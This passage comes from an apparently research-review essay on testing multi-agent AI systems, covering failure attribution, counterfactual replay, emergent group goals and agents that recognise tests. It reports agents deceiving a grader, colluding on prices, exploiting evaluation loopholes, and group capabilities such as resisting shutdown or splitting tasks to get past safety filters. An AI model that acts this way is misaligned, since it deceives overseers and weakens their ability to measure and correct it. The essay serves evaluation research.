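| The same, with re-running | 220 natural failures | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Liao and colleagues | 58 from a hand-built system | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Liao and colleagues | 126 from generated systems | 66.7 | 50.0 |
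| Deng and colleagues, best model | 184 natural failures | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | 300 injected failures (89 for the agent) | 85.4 | 80.3 |

Liao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both used Zhang and colleagues' 184 failures, so their results show real progress on the same problem. Part of that progress comes from better models. Deng and colleagues ran one of the original methods, which repeatedly halves the log, with the recent model GLM-5.2. It found 31.5 per cent of the steps, roughly twice as many as with GPT-4o. Specialised training has also helped. *AgenTracer*, a small model trained for this task, outperformed much larger general models in 2025, but in Liao and colleagues' comparison it found only 20.7 per cent of the steps in the hand-built system and 37.3 per cent in the generated ones.

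The figure of 80.3 per cent is for failures whose cause is much easier to find. *ReCast* (2026) describes how researchers made the failures in that benchmark, Who&When Pro, by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This method reliably labels the step that caused the failure, but the inserted error may stand out from the rest of the log. When Deng and colleagues showed GLM-5.2 the whole log, it found the faulty step in 69.7 per cent of injected failures and 17.9 per cent of natural ones.

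Missing records matter even more when agents have different principals. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy on the step fell from 30 to 17 per cent. An investigator working for the café would be in a similar position, because she could read the roaster's messages but not the instructions and files that produced them.

Even with better records, researchers can disagree about which step to blame for a failure. Chen and colleagues blame a reviewer agent if it missed an earlier mistake that it was supposed to catch. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the original mistake would be the decisive error, because correcting it would also have saved the run. The same log can therefore have two correct answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this by accepting that several steps can contribute to a failure.

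### Running the failure again

Another weakness of most attribution methods is that they judge from the log whether a correction would have saved the run, without making the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a transcript alone can't separate the cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it.

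Pakhomov and Nijkamp's analysis of a benchmark for attacks on agents shows how a benchmark's design can affect its results. In 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the harmful text had reached the agent in a response from an online service. This mostly reflected the benchmark's design, since 84.6 per cent of the tasks they had labelled delivered the harmful text this way. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference in risk between these responses and local files.

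They propose saving the state of the environment partway through a run, changing only one thing in the history the agent sees, and letting the run continue. To test whether a false stock report made the café's agent overpay, an investigator would go back to the moment before the purchase, replace the report with a true one, and run the purchase many times with each version.

This requires an accurate copy of the saved moment, which can be hard to get. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. They replaced the language model with a fixed script to remove one source of variation. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

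The copies lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved this too, all 24 states matched the original. An ordinary check would probably have missed the fault, because the copies matched one another and the final score was the same in every condition. The researchers did not measure whether such differences would change how agents built on language models behave.

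An exact repeat may be impossible with hosted models because the same input can produce different output. An investigator can instead continue the unchanged run many times and check whether the range of results matches that of the original system. In a group of 50 agents, the order in which messages arrive may also vary, so the copy would have to preserve that order or the investigator would have to let it vary across the repeated runs.

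Even repeating a run perfectly can fail to show which agent caused a failure. If 40 shopping agents overload a service that can handle only 33, stopping any one of them doesn't prevent the overload, so by Zhang and colleagues' definition no agent made a decisive error. With 34 agents, stopping any one would be enough, and the rule of choosing the earliest decisive error would blame whichever agent acted first.

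Another option is to divide the blame among the agents. The Shapley value, a standard tool in game theory, does this by averaging the difference each agent makes over every order in which the agents could have joined. For the overloaded service, it assigns each of the 40 agents a fortieth of the responsibility. That division is fair, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know which agent to repair, because the problem is the number of agents.

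### When a group has a goal of its own

People may be tempted to treat a group itself as the agent when none of its members is at fault. Schmidt Sciences uses "collective agent" for a group with coherent goals, strategies or capabilities that nobody could predict from its members in isolation. Darius and colleagues similarly define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises through interaction and can't be deduced or explained from the behaviour of its parts.

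Under these definitions, whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on how well people can predict it. The overloaded service would not count, because its failure is easy to predict, while a private code might count only until somebody learns to predict when such codes appear. A tester with a poor theory of individual agents would also count most behaviour as emergent. Darius and colleagues sort cases using Jochen Fromm's typology, which distinguishes systems by how the whole acts back on its parts. This helps describe cases but doesn't tell a tester which ones to count as emergent.

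Tomašev and colleagues treat a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve as a sign of a patchwork intelligence. Checking for this sign avoids the problem of prediction, because a tester can compare the group with its members. But it is hard to show that a member can't solve a task. If an agent fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, by the same calculation as for zero failures.

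Collective goals are harder to measure than collective capabilities. A cartel of coffee roasters that returns to a high price after a tester forces the price down acts as though it had a goal, but each roaster's own pursuit of profit explains this. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their own runs to help others, which looks more like evidence of a collective goal, but some of those agents expected to fail anyway.

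To show that a group had a goal of its own, a tester would have to find an outcome that the group kept pursuing although none of its members had it as a goal. This would mean blocking the outcome in different ways, replacing members and changing their instructions, and seeing whether the group still found a way to reach it. Testing every possible subset of 50 agents would take 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) experiments. A definition based on every state the group can reach also involves too many cases to check, since 10 agents with 20 possible states each have about 10 trillion combined states.

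Schmidt Sciences objects that existing proposals, such as those of Szabo and Teo (2015) and Jørgensen and colleagues (2025), either need an infeasible number of observations and interventions or rely on simplified descriptions of the parts or the whole that are hard to apply in practice. For instance, a theory might treat each agent as having a short list of possible states, while a real agent's memory can contain any text.

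The funders also ask for narrower tests of whether a combination of agents has a specific dangerous capability or goal that its members lack. Examples include resisting shutdown, splitting up a task to get past each agent's safety filter, and gaining resources. This is probably the better approach for now, because a tester can decide what would count as resisting shutdown without first settling what it means for a group to want something.

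### Agents that recognise a test

All these measurements come from the testbed, and agents may behave differently elsewhere because they can tell that they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

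The size of the error depends on how often agents recognise the test and how much this changes their behaviour. Let a be the share of runs in which they recognise it, r their rate of misconduct in those runs, and q their rate in the rest. The tester will measure

ar + (1 − a)q.

If agents recognise the test in 60 per cent of runs, and misbehave in 1 per cent of those runs and 10 per cent of the rest, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.6 per cent. If they never mistake deployment for a test, the rate in deployment will be 10 per cent.

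A group of agents is more likely than a single agent to recognise a test environment. If each of 50 agents has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing that a market is simulated, the chance that at least one notices is 92 per cent, and that agent can tell the others. The true chance is probably lower, because copies of one model tend to notice the same things. Even so, a tester who measured recognition only in single agents could badly underestimate it in groups.

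A test can also overstate misconduct. An agent that believes it is playing a business game may form a cartel because it thinks no real customer will pay more. The agents on OpenAI's message board spent days trying to deceive a grader that OpenAI was not using, so believing they were being tested led to more misconduct. Testers therefore can't treat every result as the minimum misconduct to expect in real use.

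None of the multi-agent experiments described so far appears to have varied how realistic the setting looked while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do this fairly easily by running one market with invented company names and round prices, and another with names, prices and delivery problems taken from real records, with identical costs and incentives in both. A large difference in the agents' conduct would be a reason for caution about test results, but a small one would not be very reassuring, since the agents might have recognised both markets as tests.

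### Comparing tests with deployment

There is more evidence about other differences between tests and deployment. The more than hundredfold gap that OpenAI found on ExploitGym suggests that testing a model without a public product's instructions and surrounding software can greatly exaggerate how often the product would misbehave. The test was still relevant to OpenAI's internal agents, which did run without those instructions and software.

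A tidy test environment can also make agents look better than they are. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when testers put the program into a correct state before each one, but 36.5 per cent when they inherited whatever the earlier repairs had left behind. In a company, agents usually inherit other agents' work, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

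The way a testbed delivers messages can affect its results. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, Chen Kuan-Yen and colleagues took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared in their own reasoning. A testbed that passes other agents' messages to a model as user messages might therefore produce different results from one that passes the same messages as tool output.

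These findings suggest changes that testbed designers could make now, such as using the product's real instructions, starting from files that other agents have already changed, and delivering messages the way the product does. ChainSWE's lower score shows that such details can change a result by over 20 percentage points. But a more realistic test may still be inaccurate, and the only way to find out is to compare its predictions with what happens in deployment.

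A marketplace operator could check a testbed by using it to predict what share of next month's orders will end in dispute, publishing the prediction, and then counting the disputes. If the prediction is 2 per cent and the actual share is 6 per cent, the designers will know the testbed leaves out something important. Schmidt Sciences asks for methods that use deployment data in this way. The data will be hard to get when agents have different principals, because each company holds only part of the record and may consider it a trade secret.

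Until researchers have such comparisons, they can at least state the conditions under which they expect a result to hold. A good start would be to say which of Reid and colleagues' three tiers of shared authority the result applies to, since there may be nobody on the open internet to run a safeguard that works in one company's team of agents. For Anthropic's pricing game, the conditions would include three to eight sellers with identical costs, all built on Claude models and told to maximise profit. The result gives much less reason to expect collusion among 200 sellers using different models.

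Results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues point out that some oversight methods rely on properties of current models that may not last. A monitor that reads agents' written reasoning might do well in a test today and badly in two years if later models put less of their reasoning into words.

### What simple games can predict

The sharpest disagreement about realism is over simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The joint call mostly excludes them, although the funders acknowledge that earlier work with stylised games has made important progress.

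The main argument for the exclusion is that capable agents do things that a fixed payoff table leaves out. A game about sharing a codebase might let each agent wait, negotiate or overwrite the others' work. A researcher who listed the possible moves beforehand would probably have missed the disguised code and the tournament in Anthropic's experiment.

Memory is another reason to doubt test results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Liu Jiayuan and colleagues in which agents played 80 rounds of a game that sets individual gain against the common good. With its real history, one model cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced nearly all of that history with invented records of cooperation, the figure rose to 97.4 per cent. Weaker models changed less. Because a model's cooperation can depend so heavily on the history it is given, a short game with no history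 is weak evidence of how it will treat a long-standing business partner.

But Liu and colleagues found this in a simple game. In a real company, they would have had trouble changing an agent's history without also changing its work, tools and colleagues. A simple game also has a known solution, so researchers can tell whether a price is above the competitive level, and they can run the game thousands of times at little expense. The funders' rule could therefore exclude some of the best ways to isolate a cause.

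Some evidence also suggests that simple games can predict behaviour in richer settings. Claude agents colluded both in Anthropic's pricing game and in the much richer Vending-Bench Arena. This supports using the game as a warning sign, but it is weak evidence that the game can rank models, because agents were told to make money in both tests and collusion disappeared from the Arena in September.

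A direct comparison would help to settle the dispute. Researchers could test 10 models in a simple pricing game and in a realistic market, then check whether the models that collude most in one also collude most in the other. With only 10 models, the correlation between the two rankings would have to be at least about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They would also need to repeat the comparison for other kinds of behaviour, since a game that predicts price-fixing well might not predict sabotage.
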